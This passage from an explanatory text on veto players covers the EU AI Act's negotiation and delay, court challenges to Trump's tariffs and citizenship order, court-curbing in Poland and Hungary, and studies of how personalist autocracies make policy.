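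Even the average depends on the date of the calculation. The Northern Ireland Assembly's *The EU law-making process* (2024) gives an average of only 13 months for laws completed by December 2022, when slower ones such as the AI Act were still under negotiation.

Part of the delay came from a change in the technology. The Commission's proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT a week before the governments settled their position, and Parliament then added requirements for the models behind such systems. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these models, after French and German developers had lobbied their governments. The three countries had about 47 per cent of the EU's population, above the 35 per cent needed to block a law, but blocking also requires at least four governments. The final text kept binding rules but reserved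 the strictest for the most powerful models, and all 27 governments endorsed it in February 2024.

A change to the timetable went much faster. The rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed were late. The Commission proposed a postponement on 19 November 2025, and negotiators for Parliament and the governments agreed on it less than six months later, in May 2026. They moved these rules to December 2027, and those for AI built into products with their own safety rules to August 2028. The same institutions had to agree as before, but this time they faced a deadline. If they had missed it, companies would have had to meet the requirements without the standards that explained how.

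The postponement did not affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can open a case without a vote in Parliament or among the governments.

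## Courts as a veto that often comes after the decision

Coalition partners and second chambers approve or block a policy before it takes effect, but judges often rule on it only afterwards. For example, a company that the Commission fines under the AI Act can ask the EU's court to cancel the fine.

Tsebelis counts a court as a veto player if it can reject a law as unconstitutional, because politicians then cannot go ahead without the court's agreement. He doesn't count a court that only interprets ordinary laws, because a legislature that dislikes the interpretation can rewrite the law.

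### Review before and after a law takes effect

France's Constitutional Council can review a law after parliament has passed it but before the president signs it. The president, the prime minister, the head of either chamber or 60 members of either chamber can refer a law to the Council, which then has a month to decide, or eight days if the government declares the matter urgent. Macron's increase in the pension age got through parliament on 20 March 2023. The Council approved its main provisions on 14 April, and he signed the law that night. The review added 25 days but settled the main constitutional questions before the higher pension age took effect.

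Early review also gives the Council influence over a law's wording. In January 1982 it rejected parts of a law that nationalised banks and large companies, mainly because of the compensation for shareholders. The Socialist majority wrote more generous terms, and the new law was in force within a month. Tsebelis, citing Alec Stone's research, writes that majorities of both left and right in this period copied the Council's exact words into laws so that it would not strike them down.

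Since 2010, people in France have also been able to challenge a law already in force if it affects a court case they are involved in. American federal courts do not review laws before signature, as France does. A challenger there needs standing, so they must show a specific injury that the policy causes or is about to cause and that a court could remedy. There may therefore be nobody who can sue over a policy that harms everyone slightly.

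### Rulings that a legislature can reverse

Suppose the childcare law is vague about the state's share, and the parties that favour 30, 50 and 70 per cent govern together. Judges can interpret the law as requiring any share in the core, from 30 to 70 per cent, without fear that the parties will overrule them. If the judges required 90 per cent, the parties would agree to lower it.

Tsebelis concludes that courts have more freedom to interpret laws where there are many veto players. He cites Nicos Alivizatos, who found the most active judges in such countries, and a study by Bednar, Ferejohn and Garrett, who found that the European Court of Justice became less active once governments no longer needed unanimity. The court may also have become less active because it had fewer basic questions left to settle by then.

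Britain, with one veto player, can overturn court rulings relatively quickly. In November 2023 the UK Supreme Court ruled that the government could not lawfully send asylum seekers to Rwanda, because Rwanda might return them to the countries they had fled. In April 2024, just over five months later, Parliament passed a law declaring Rwanda safe. But the government called an election before any deportation flights had left, and its successor dropped the plan. Although Parliament could overturn the ruling, the delay was long enough to stop the policy.

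Usually only a constitutional amendment or the court itself can reverse a constitutional ruling. Tsebelis points out that judges can sometimes choose whether to base a ruling on the constitution, and so how hard it will be to overrule them.

### Do judges add a constraint of their own?

In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis argues that even a court with the power to strike down laws often makes little difference, because the politicians who choose the judges absorb it, meaning that the court would not block a change they all support. If several parties have to agree on a judge, they will exclude anyone with extreme views. In Germany, for example, electing a constitutional judge takes a two-thirds majority in the Bundestag or the Bundesrat. If the three childcare parties chose a judge who wanted 55 per cent, that judge would not block a change all three supported.

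But judges often outlast the politicians who chose them. Members of France's Constitutional Council serve for nine years and American federal judges for life. When the Council rejected the nationalisation law in 1982, opponents of the Socialists had appointed all nine of its members. If parties wanting 10, 20 and 30 per cent replaced the government in the childcare example, a judge who wanted 55 per cent would be well outside their range. Judges may also disagree with their appointers about what a shared principle requires, as Ganghof found with German taxes.

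*Constitutional courts as veto players* applies Tsebelis's own model to this dispute. It adds a court to the other veto players and checks whether the court's preferences fall within their range, instead of assuming they always or never do. This works better than a fixed rule because the answer can change after any election or judicial appointment.

The absorption argument is also weaker when an executive acts alone. A judge whose views lie between those of Congress and the president adds no further constraint on laws they pass together, but may be the only person who can stop an order the president issues without Congress.

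### 324 days of emergency tariffs

Someone who challenges an American executive order can ask a judge to suspend it immediately. A temporary restraining order does this for days or weeks, and a preliminary injunction normally lasts until the judge decides the case. Challengers usually have to show that they are likely to win and that they would otherwise suffer harm that a later ruling could not repair. If the government loses, it can appeal and ask a higher court for a stay, which would put the judge's order on hold and let the policy continue during the appeal.

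Trump's tariffs went through almost all of these steps. The Constitution gives Congress the power to set tariffs, and Congress has delegated parts of that power to the president in several laws. Trump instead used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. The Congressional Research Service's *Court Decisions Regarding Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2025) explains that the act lets a president "regulate" imports in an emergency but does not mention tariffs. Trump ordered tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China on 1 February 2025 and on nearly every country on 2 April.

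The dates of the main legal steps come from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's entry for *V.O.S. Selections, Inc. v. Trump* and the Supreme Court's docket for *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2025).

| Date | What happened | Days since the worldwide order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 April 2025 | Trump orders tariffs of at least 10 per cent on nearly all countries | 0 |
| 14 April | Five businesses sue in the Court of International Trade | 12 |
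| 22 April | The trade court refuses a temporary restraining order | 20 |
| 28 May | The trade court rules the tariffs unlawful and orders the government to stop them | 56 |
| 29 May | An appeals court puts that order on hold, and on 10 June extends the stay for the whole appeal | 57 |
| 29 August | The appeals court agrees that the tariffs are unlawful, but they stay in force | 149 |
| 9 September | The Supreme Court takes the case | 160 |
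| 5 November | The Supreme Court hears the arguments | 217 |
| 20 February 2026 | The Supreme Court rules against the tariffs, six to three | 324 |
| 24 February | Collection ends, and a replacement tariff begins | 328 |

The trade court decided the case 44 days after the businesses sued. The appeals took another 268 days, while the government kept collecting the tariffs. Trump could change the tariffs much faster than judges could review them. According to the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), he raised the new rate on Chinese goods from 34 to 84 per cent less than a week after imposing it, and to 125 per cent the next day.

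Two of the six justices in the majority, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, were Trump's own appointees, which counts against the view that presidents absorb the courts they appoint. The majority held only that the 1977 act does not authorise tariffs, so Congress could pass a law that does. That is unlikely, because Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027.

The trade court had refused to suspend the tariffs in April 2025 because the businesses had not shown they would suffer immediate and irreparable harm before it could hold a hearing. The government can refund a tariff, but refunds have been slow. Rogelberg (2026), in *Despite Trump administration’s efforts to limit tariff refunds*, put the total to be repaid at $166 billion, of which the government had repaid more than $115 billion by August. Thousands of importers were still waiting in November, including small businesses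 whose claims had run into technical errors.

The government wanted to repay tariffs only to the importers who had sued. When a trade court judge ordered refunds for all importers, government lawyers argued that he had overstepped his authority, according to ABC News' *Government fights trade judge’s order for tariff refunds to all importers* (2026). A class action on behalf of more than 330,000 importers was still before him in November. Even if all the importers are repaid, shoppers who paid higher prices will get some of the money only if sellers pass it on, and the refunds won't restore the customers that businesses lost in the meantime.

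The ruling did not end Trump's tariff policy. The same day, he announced a replacement tariff of 10 per cent on imports from all countries, along with investigations that could support longer-lasting tariffs (White & Case, *Trump Administration Imposes 10% Section 122 Tariff* (2026)). The new tariff took effect four days later, just as the government stopped collecting the old ones (*Understanding the New Section 122 Tariffs* (2026)).

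The replacement tariff was imposed under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows such tariffs for only 150 days unless Congress extends them. The trade court ruled against this tariff too, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold on 12 May, according to TariffLens' *Section 122 Tariff Expiration July 2026* (2026). The tariff expired on 24 July, and that day tariffs of 10 or 12.5 per cent on 60 economies took effect under Section 301 of the same act, as Townsend, Lo and colleagues (2026) describe in *Trump Administration Implements Replacement Tariffs Covering Most U.S. Imports*.

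The courts did make some difference. Monthly revenue from import taxes fell from a peak of $31.4 billion in October 2025 to $22 billion in March and April 2026 (Wiseman, 2026, *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall*). Section 301 also requires the government to find that a country trades unfairly, so it is poorly suited to changing a rate overnight.

### When one judge can stop a policy for everyone

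Trump's order denying citizenship to some children born in the United States never came into force, although it took longer than the tariffs to reach a final ruling. He signed it on 20 January 2025, and a judge in Seattle suspended it three days later. The Supreme Court held it unconstitutional on 30 June 2026, more than 17 months later (Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Barbara* (2026)). The tariffs were in force for most of a year because the appeals court put the ruling against them on hold. An early suspension that survives appeal can matter more to the people a policy affects than the date of the final judgment.

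Several judges had blocked the citizenship order with nationwide injunctions, which stop the government from applying a policy to anyone, including people who have not sued. Such injunctions make each of more than 600 federal trial judges a possible veto player, so the government has to win every case to keep its policy in force. If challengers bring ten cases against an order, and each judge independently has a one in five chance of suspending it, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent.

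In *Trump v. CASA*, decided on 27 June 2025, the Supreme Court ruled that federal judges probably lack the power to issue injunctions broader than necessary to give the plaintiffs complete relief. A challenger who wins in one court may therefore protect nobody else, and the government can keep applying the policy to other people until they also sue or a higher court settles the question.

Opponents of the citizenship order soon found another way to block it. *APA Relief May Blunt Justices' Universal Injunction Ruling*, by Wolff and Das, describes a class action, a lawsuit on behalf of everyone in the same position, that lawyers filed in New Hampshire on the day of the CASA decision. Within two weeks a judge had provisionally recognised the class and suspended the order for all its members. Getting a class recognised was easier here than it would be for many policies, because the order treated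 all the children concerned in much the same way. A judge may refuse to recognise a class if the policy affects its members very differently.

*In CASA You Missed It* (Sohoni 2026) lists other routes that *Trump v. CASA* left open. For example, state governments can sue, and courts can still grant universal remedies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules. Sohoni argues that the Trump administration has consistently overstated how much the decision restricts judges. Just Security's *Pathways to "universal" relief after Trump v. CASA* notes that the decision rested only on a 1789 law. Congress could therefore restore judges' wider power, unless the Court later finds that the Constitution forbids it too.

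Judges have issued fewer nationwide injunctions since CASA. The Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* counted 34 cases in which judges issued them in roughly the first five months of Trump's second term. Fourteen of those injunctions were still in effect a year after the decision. Legis1, summarising the same research, reports 16 new ones in the year after CASA. The rate fell from about seven a month to just over one, but CASA may not explain the whole drop. New presidents issue many of their most disputed orders in their first months, and lawyers now often get a similar result through class actions or suits against agencies.

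### How governments escape the veto

Tsebelis warns that politicians may reconsider a court's role if it keeps using the constitution to block them. Judges have no police, so a government can ignore their rulings. It can also pack the court with friendly judges, take subjects out of its jurisdiction or make it too slow to matter. In Poland, a new government used most of these methods and took control of the Constitutional Tribunal in just under 14 months.

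Poland's Law and Justice party won the election of 25 October 2015. The outgoing parliament had just chosen five judges for the 15-member Constitutional Tribunal, although two of the seats would become vacant only after its term ended. President Andrzej Duda, an ally of the winning party, refused to swear in any of the five. On 2 December the new parliament chose five others, and he swore in four of them overnight. On 3 December the Tribunal ruled that three of the original choices had been valid.

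Later that month parliament passed a law requiring 13 judges to sit in the most important cases. The Tribunal's president accepted only two of the new judges, so only 12 could sit. The law also required a two-thirds majority for rulings by the full court and made the Tribunal take cases in order of arrival, so a challenge to a new law would have had to wait behind older cases. The 12 judges struck the law down on 9 March 2016. The government refused to publish the ruling, and in Poland a ruling takes effect only when it is published. When the Tribunal president's term ended that December, Duda appointed one of the new judges to replace him, and the three disputed judges took their seats.

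*Judicial Independence and Court Curbing* (Versteeg 2026) compares Poland with Hungary, where the government changed both the membership and the jurisdiction of a court that had repeatedly constrained it. On 26 October 2010 the Hungarian Constitutional Court struck down a 98 per cent tax on large severance payments. The governing parties had the two-thirds majority in parliament needed to amend the constitution. Three weeks later, on 16 November, parliament barred the court from reviewing most tax and budget laws and passed the tax again. In 2011 it enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15.

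Governments seldom abolish courts. Petrov argues in *Dejudicialization of Politics in the Era of Populism* that doing so would be damaging and unnecessary, because a government can use a court full of allies to make its policies look legitimate and to act against its opponents. Such a court can also change policy when parliament has not. In October 2020 the Polish Tribunal removed the legal ground for nearly all of the country's lawful abortions, after bills to do the same had stalled in parliament.

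Friendly judges can also remain in office after the government that chose them loses power. Hungary's constitutional judges serve for 12 years, so those chosen under Viktor Orbán stayed on when he lost the 2026 election. His successor, Péter Magyar, repeatedly asked the heads of the main constitutional offices to resign by the end of May. IACL-AIDC Blog's *Constitutional Reconstruction and Removal of Veto Players* (2026) describes how such holdovers could obstruct a new government, as they already had in Poland. The Polish government that replaced Law and Justice in December 2023 stopped publishing the Tribunal's rulings a few months later, as Law and Justice had done in 2016.

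## Who can block an autocrat, and whether policy moves faster without them

A ruler who controls the courts may still have to worry about generals, party leaders or relatives. If they could remove him, he has good reason to make sure they will tolerate a policy before he announces it, even if the constitution gives them no vote.

A dictator's allies need to act together to restrain him. A new dictator usually owes his position to a group that helped him seize it, and Escribà-Folch and Timoneda, in *Personalism in Dictatorships*, describe the threat of a coup as that group's main defence against him. If its members are already divided, he can bargain with them separately and play them off against each other. Oil money and foreign protection also help him by making him less dependent on his allies. A failed coup often strengthens him, since it gives him a reason to purge his opponents and makes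 new threats less believable for a while. Once nobody in the party or the army can refuse him, the country is a personalist autocracy.

### Eight signs of personal rule

Outsiders seldom learn who objected to what in a private meeting, so researchers look for visible evidence. Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz recorded eight signs of personal rule in the world's autocracies from 1946 to 2010.

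| In the party and government | In the army and security services |
|---|---|
| Officials need personal loyalty to the ruler to get a post | The ruler personally controls the security services |
| The ruler created a new party after taking power | The ruler promotes loyal officers or forces others to retire |
| The ruler controls appointments to the party's executive committee | The ruler has created a guard or paramilitary force loyal to himself |
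| The committee does not exist, or approves whatever the ruler decides | The ruler imprisons or kills officers without a fair trial |

A statistical model combines the eight into a score from 0 to 1 for each ruler in each year. Geddes had earlier put each autocracy into a single class, such as personalist, military or party rule, for as long as it lasted. That method could not show a party leader slowly becoming a personalist ruler. Using the yearly scores, Escribà-Folch and Timoneda found that a ruler's personal power grows quickly on average in the first years and more slowly after about 20 years, and that long-serving rulers take more control of the army than of the party. But half of all rulers leave within about five years, so the averages for later years cover only those who stayed in power.

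Only one of the eight signs, the committee that approves everything, is directly about policy. The rest concern jobs, organisations and force. A high score is good evidence that nobody can easily punish the ruler for ignoring them, but weaker evidence that a ministry or a provincial governor will obey him.

A high personalism score also does not mean that a regime is harsher. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) illustrates the difference with two examples. The Soviet Union after Stalin was a strict dictatorship with fairly strong party institutions, while Turkey under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan mixes democratic and autocratic features but concentrates power in one man.

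### How many autocracies are personalist

The V-Dem Institute, which rates the world's political systems, counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies in its 2026 report, according to WEXFO's *V-Dem 2026 freedom of expression under historic pressure* (2026). There is no equally precise count of personalist regimes. Blattman and colleagues put the current number at "a few dozen", depending on the measure. Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright earlier estimated that personalist regimes rose from 23 per cent of autocracies in 1988 to 40 per cent by 2017, as quoted in Democracy Digest's *The new dictators*. If that share still held, about 37 of V-Dem's 92 autocracies would be personalist, although the two lists define autocracy differently.

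Researchers agree much more on which countries are autocracies than on which autocracies are personalist. Blattman and colleagues compared eight common measures of autocracy and found correlations between 0.73 and 0.92, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlations among six measures that could identify personalist rule were only 0.12 to 0.46. The measures differ on China under Mao, and on Iran under both the Shah and the ayatollahs.

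Measures of an autocrat's power disagree partly because they record different things. *An index of personal power* explains that some researchers look for legal or practical limits on the ruler, some look at how long one person has dominated the regime, and others make an overall judgement. Henisz's index scores three quarters of the autocratic cases in Blattman and colleagues' data as zero, so it is poor at distinguishing a lone ruler from a party committee.

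China today is the most important disputed case. Science Norway's *This type of dictator is becoming more common*, based on interviews with political scientists in Oslo, classes it as personalist, along with Russia, Belarus, North Korea, Eritrea and others, because Xi Jinping has gathered power that the party leadership used to share. Someone who classifies by formal institutions would still call it a one-party state. The same article puts Saudi Arabia in a separate class of absolute monarchies, although its king can triple a tax by decree. A claim about how personalist regimes behave is therefore more convincing if it holds under several of these definitions.

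### Whom the ruler has to keep happy

Even a ruler whose decisions nobody can block needs some people's support. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow built a theory on this point in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). In their theory, the selectorate is everyone with some say in choosing the ruler, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the ruler needs to stay in power. In a democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and the winning coalition is a large share of it. In an autocracy, the winning coalition may be a few hundred officers and officials.

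Suppose a ruler has $1 billion a year to spend on keeping support. He could give $1 million to each member of a coalition of 1,000 people, but only $100 to each member of a coalition of 10 million. With the larger coalition, he would do better to spend the money on roads or schools that all of them can use. The theory predicts that leaders with small coalitions will favour private rewards and those with large ones public goods. It also suggests that outsiders can buy a policy more cheaply when the coalition is small.

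The size of the selectorate matters too. Suppose the 1,000 supporters come from a ruling party with 100,000 members, and a rival asks them to change sides. He may reward them at first, but once in power he can choose a new coalition from the whole party. If he chooses at random, each of them has a 1 per cent chance of a lasting place. They therefore have a strong reason to stay loyal, and the ruler can pay them less. In a junta where a general needs the support of 10 out of 20 senior officers, each officer would have a 50 per cent chance of a place under a new leader, and so can demand much more.

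A member of a winning coalition is not always a veto player. A ruler who needs the support of 1,000 of his party's 100,000 members can replace any one of them from the other 99,000. The coalition can stop him only if enough members leave at once, which is why personalist rulers try to keep them divided. But an officer in a small junta may have a veto, because the leader can't easily replace him.

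The theory is hard to test because there is no record of whose support a dictator needs. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues estimated coalition size from features such as how a country chooses its leader, which also distinguish democracies from autocracies. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone (2008) reanalysed the data and found that many of the reported effects of coalition size did not hold once they properly accounted for democracy. The theory's reasoning about loyalty is therefore more useful here than its estimates.

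### How China's ministries delay laws

China's legislature, the National People's Congress, rarely rejects a bill in a final vote, but 48 per cent of the laws in its legislative plans did not pass within the planned period, and about 12 per cent took more than ten years. These figures come from Rory Truex's article *Authoritarian Gridlock?*, as reported in NPC Observer's *Scholarship Highlight Haste and Delay in the Chinese Legislative System* (2018).

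The first figure needs careful interpretation. NPC Observer's *Analysis of 13th NPCSC Legislative Plan Pt. 2* (2020) explains that the plans include both bills that the legislature should in principle finish within its five-year term and bills that still need work. A missed target may mean only that the planners were optimistic, but that is a less convincing explanation for a wait of more than ten years.

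More recent Chinese bills also took months. NPC Observer's *Term Review* (2023) timed all 110 that the legislature passed in its 2018–23 term. A bill normally goes through three reviews, and the 51 bills that did so took 9.8 months on average. The 36 with two reviews took 4.6 months. The average across all 110 is about six months even if the single-review bills are counted as taking no time. German laws that needed the Bundesrat's consent took about five and a half months in Reutter's study. The Chinese average partly reflects scheduling, since the committee that handles most bills meets only every two months, but it gives no sign that a legislature without opposition parties works faster.

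Government agencies cause some of the delay. By an unwritten rule, lawmakers should settle all the main issues in a bill before its second review, so an agency with a serious objection can delay the bill without having a formal veto. Between 2011 and 2014, an amendment to the Budget Law took 32 months as the Ministry of Finance fought the central bank for control of the national treasury and lost. In 2006, industry regulators and state-owned companies persuaded the government to exempt their industries from the planned Anti-Monopoly Law. The Ministry of Commerce and its academic allies reopened the question in the legislature, which removed the exemption before passing the law in 2007.

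When the leaders are united and in a hurry, these obstacles disappear. In June 2020 the legislature reviewed the national security law for Hong Kong twice in 12 days, in secret. The same legislature took 56 months over a revision of the Securities Law, which it put on hold after the stock market crash of 2015.

Truex argues that such differences depend on whether the ruling coalition is divided and whether the public suddenly starts paying attention. His main case is the Food Safety Law. The legislature first reviewed it in December 2007 and passed it in February 2009, after contaminated infant formula had made about 300,000 children ill.

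Public attention can also stop a change. China set its retirement ages in 1958, at 60 for men and 50 or 55 for women, when life expectancy was below 49. By 2024 life expectancy was 78, and the main pension fund was on course to run out of money by 2035. *Delaying Retirement via Procedural Shortcut* reports that the labour ministry was studying higher ages by 2005 and that the party made them official policy in 2013, but polls kept finding overwhelming opposition and no plan followed. Then, on 10 September 2024, the legislature announced that it was considering a bill. It passed the bill three days later, using a type of decision that needs only one review and no public consultation.

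China's pension reform was one of the fastest anywhere from announcement to adoption, but it took 19 years from the first official study. France's 2023 increase in the retirement age took about three months from announcement to signature.

### Do autocrats adjust their budgets sooner?

The retirement reform is a clear example of a punctuation. In *Budgetary Change in Authoritarian and Democratic Regimes*, Baumgartner, Carammia and colleagues (2017) used government budgets to test two opposing hypotheses about whether autocracies produce more punctuations than democracies.

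Under the institutional efficiency hypothesis, an autocrat needs agreement from fewer people and can move money as soon as advisers see a reason to. Problems have less time to build up, so the budget should change in moderate steps. Under the informational advantage hypothesis, democratic leaders hear about problems earlier, from journalists, opposition parties and voters, and risk losing office if they ignore them. Autocrats can ignore a problem until it threatens the regime, but then have to make a much larger change.

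To tell the two patterns apart, the researchers used L-kurtosis, a number that is high when spending changes little in most years but occasionally jumps. It is based on random draws of four yearly changes, ranked from the biggest cut to the biggest increase. The numerator is the gap between the two extremes minus three times the gap between the middle two, averaged over many draws. The denominator is twice the average gap between two changes drawn at random.

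For example, if spending on schools is equally likely to change by any amount from −10 to +10 per cent each year, its L-kurtosis is 0. If it instead has a nine in ten chance of staying the same each year and otherwise rises or falls by 50 per cent, its L-kurtosis is 0.76. The average size of the yearly change is 5 per cent in both cases, so the measure captures the pattern of change and not the amount. A bell curve has an L-kurtosis of 0.123, and the upper limit is 1.

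Baumgartner and colleagues calculated how much each spending category changed each year, in most cases relative to the total budget. They compared different periods within each country, using ratings from Freedom House, an American organisation that scores political rights and civil liberties. Malta's records begin long before those ratings, so they compared its years under British rule with its years of independence.

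| Country | Freer period | L-kurtosis | Less free period | L-kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Partly free, 1998–2003 | 0.446 | Not free, 2004–06 and 2010–14 | 0.515 |
| Turkey | Free, 1973–78 | 0.657 | Partly free, 1970–72 and 1979–2004 | 0.706 |
| Brazil | Free, 2002–10 | 0.321 | Partly free, 1972–85 and 1995–2001 | 0.354 |
| Malta | Independent, 2001–11 | 0.499 | Direct British rule, from 1827 to 1921 | 0.652 |

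Malta scored 0.569 in the intervening period, when it was a self-governing colony. In all four countries, policy stayed nearly unchanged for longer and then jumped more sharply during the less free periods, as the informational advantage hypothesis predicts.

The differences within Russia, Turkey and Brazil are small, however. Turkey scored higher when it was free than Russia did when it was not, so something other than political freedom accounts for most of the variation between countries. Turkey's free period lasted only six years. Brazil's partly free period includes seven years of elected civilian government, and an older measure, ordinary kurtosis, gives the opposite result for Brazil (87 for the partly free years and 231 for the free ones). Ordinary kurtosis depends heavily on a few extreme values, which is a good reason to prefer L-kurtosis, but the Brazilian result is still not strong,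 because it changes with the measure.

The records also have gaps, especially for Russia and Brazil. If autocrats hide their largest and least popular changes, the true difference between regimes may be bigger than the recorded one, but nobody can check this with public budgets.

Studies of other places mostly agree. In Hong Kong, Wai Fung Lam and Kwan Nok Chan found that L-kurtosis fell from 0.713 in 1946–85 to 0.49 in 1985–2007, after the territory introduced some legislative elections. *Punctuated equilibrium in democracy and autocracy* (Sebők and Berki, 2018) analysed Hungarian budgets from 1868 to 2013 and also found fewer extreme patterns under democracy. *Punctuated Equilibrium and Progressive Friction in Socialist Autocracy, Democracy and Hybrid Regimes* covers 73 years of Hungarian politics and gives the same result for socialist rule. But Viktor Orbán's government does not fall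 clearly between democracy and autocracy, because how sharply policy jumped under him depends on whether one looks at budgets or parliamentary debates.

The most extreme figures come from China. Chan and Zhao (2016), in *Punctuated Equilibrium and the Information Disadvantage of Authoritarianism*, examined the budgets of 28 regions from 1995 to 2012 and found an average L-kurtosis of 0.87. Even the lowest regional figure, 0.659 in Guangdong, was well above those for American states (about 0.40) and Danish local governments (about 0.36).

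Chan and Zhao also compared the regions with each other and found that budgets jumped less sharply where workers brought more labour disputes. This fits the idea that officials adjust sooner when they can see problems developing. The correlation was modest, at −0.28, and regions with many disputes may differ in other ways, such as having more industry. The comparison is still the most direct evidence that information matters, because all 28 regions have the same political system.

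Vetoes also produce jumps. Among national governments in democracies, the figures Chan and Zhao collected range from 0.37 in Britain, which has a single veto player, to 0.54 in the United States. This matches Breunig's finding that institutions that obstruct change make budget shifts larger. An autocrat avoids much of that obstruction but also loses opponents who would have pointed out problems. On this evidence, losing those opponents seems to matter more than avoiding the obstruction, at least for budgets.

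None of these studies measures how long a decision takes, so their findings are consistent with an autocrat who decides late but acts within a day of deciding.

### What nobody tells the ruler

Autocrats hear about problems late partly because the people around them are afraid. The more a ruler frightens people, the less they tell him, including things he needs to know to survive. Political scientists call this the dictator's dilemma, after work by Ronald Wintrobe. Blattman and colleagues suggest that the problem is worse under personalist rule, where the ruler decides alone or with a few companions, whom he may have chosen for loyalty over competence.

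According to Jacob Nyrup, a political scientist interviewed by Science Norway, Russian intelligence services gave Vladimir Putin inaccurate information before he invaded Ukraine, and he expected an easy victory. Augusto Pinochet, the military ruler of Chile, believed he was popular and held a referendum in 1988 on whether he should stay in power. He lost and had to step down.

During the Great Leap Forward, from 1958 to 1961, Mao Zedong ordered villagers to melt down tools for steel and to kill sparrows because they ate grain. The sparrows had also been eating insects, which then multiplied and damaged the harvest. Between 15 and 45 million people died in the famine that followed. The campaign began quickly and went on for so long because hardly anyone dared to object.

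Rulers try to get round this problem with informers, opinion polls and complaint offices, and some may now try AI advisers. China has offices for citizens' complaints in almost every government department, and they handle more than ten million cases a year. But Chan and Zhao note that officials often try to make complaining difficult or risky, to deter opportunists and to keep complaints from threatening social stability or delaying reforms. The offices also cannot replace an opposition, because they can tell the leadership more about problems it already cares about but rarely change its priorities.

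### When the ruler changes

If policy depends on one person, it should change when that person is replaced. This is difficult to test, because rulers often lose power during a crisis that would have changed policy anyway. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken avoided this problem in *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005) by studying 57 leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents. The timing of such deaths has little to do with the state of the economy.

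Jones and Olken found that economic growth shifted after autocrats died, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse, and that the effect was strongest where the ruler had faced few constraints. Monetary policy, as reflected in inflation, also changed. They found no clear shift in growth after democratic leaders died. Growth is only an indirect sign of policy, and they measured constraints from formal institutions, which may not bind a personalist ruler in practice.

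Liptrot's *Personalist Property* (2023), an unfinished draft, instead uses Geddes, Wright and Frantz's scores to study seizures of foreign companies' assets. It covers 86 rulers who died or left office because of illness or accidents between 1950 and 2010. While in power, personalist rulers seized foreign assets about as often as other autocrats. In the two or so years after one left, the estimated probability of a seizure rose by 10.8 to 15.6 per cent. There was no such rise after rulers constrained by a party or army left.

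A personalist ruler may profit from foreign companies for decades and so has a reason to leave them alone. His successor has to build a new coalition quickly and may need something to reward its members with. After Laurent-Désiré Kabila took power in Congo in 1997, he tried to cancel monopoly rights and resell them to raise money. In Azerbaijan, President Heydar Aliyev died in 2003, and his son and successor later purged a minister, Farhad Aliyev, who was not a relative. The minister's brother had a joint venture with a Canadian company, and when the government gave the business to a rival, the company lost its share too.

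A regime sometimes collapses when its ruler dies or loses power. Liptrot cites Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's finding that single-party regimes survived 96 per cent of leaders' deaths in office and monarchies 95 per cent, against 78 per cent for personalist regimes. Carl Henrik Knutsen, another of the Oslo researchers, told Science Norway that a personalist regime has a more than 50 per cent chance of collapse when its ruler dies or loses power. His figure implies a much higher risk because it includes rulers who were overthrown, and those who overthrow a dictator usually want to replace his allies as well. When a personalist ruler dies naturally, the regime normally survives, but the people who benefit from it may change.

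Foreign policy shows a similar difference. In *Leadership Turnover and Foreign Policy Change* (2015), Michaela Mattes, Brett Ashley Leeds and Royce Carroll studied how countries vote at the United Nations. These votes are useful evidence because governments cast them every year and rarely need a legislature's approval. A new leader who relied on different social groups from his predecessor was more likely to change the country's voting, and this effect was larger in autocracies than in democracies. In an earlier study with Jeremy Vogel, Leeds and Mattes found the same pattern in broken alliances. The alliance result is more telling because abandoning an ally can do a country far more harm than changing a UN vote.

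Both studies suggest that a change of ruler matters less than a change in whom the ruler depends on. A new party secretary backed by the same committee as his predecessor may change policy very little. In a personalist regime, the outgoing ruler has usually weakened any body that could hold his successor to existing policy.

### Growth and economic reform

In a paper revised in January 2026, Blattman and colleagues tested the economic side of a common defence of one-man rule, that a strong leader can push through reforms a democracy would block. They used data from up to 179 countries between 1960 and 2010. By one common definition, economies grew by an average of 2.4 per cent a year in democracies, 2.31 per cent in institutionalised autocracies and 1.37 per cent in personalist ones. An extra percentage point of growth a year, compounded over 50 years, leaves a country's income 64 per cent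 higher.

Averages like these may reflect other differences between the countries. The researchers therefore followed countries as they moved from one type of regime to another, and adjusted for earlier economic trends, since governments often fall during recessions. Institutionalised autocracies did about as well as democracies under every definition they tried. A move from democracy to personalist rule was associated with a loss of around 1 per cent of national income in the first year under two of the six measures of personalism. The other four showed no clear loss.

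The penalty is therefore uncertain, and its size depends on which rulers count as personalist. A more dependable finding is that personalist regimes accounted for the gap whenever autocracies did worse than democracies. The likely reasons include lower private investment, worse public services and more unrest, though these also vary with the measure. Investors may stay away because nobody can stop the ruler from changing the rules, the concern that led Henisz to build his index.

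Blattman and colleagues found no robust difference in economic reform between regime types. Personalist autocracies scored half a point higher than institutionalised ones on an index of market reforms that averages about 42 points, a difference well within the margin of error. They also did not open their economies more or have fewer inflation crises.

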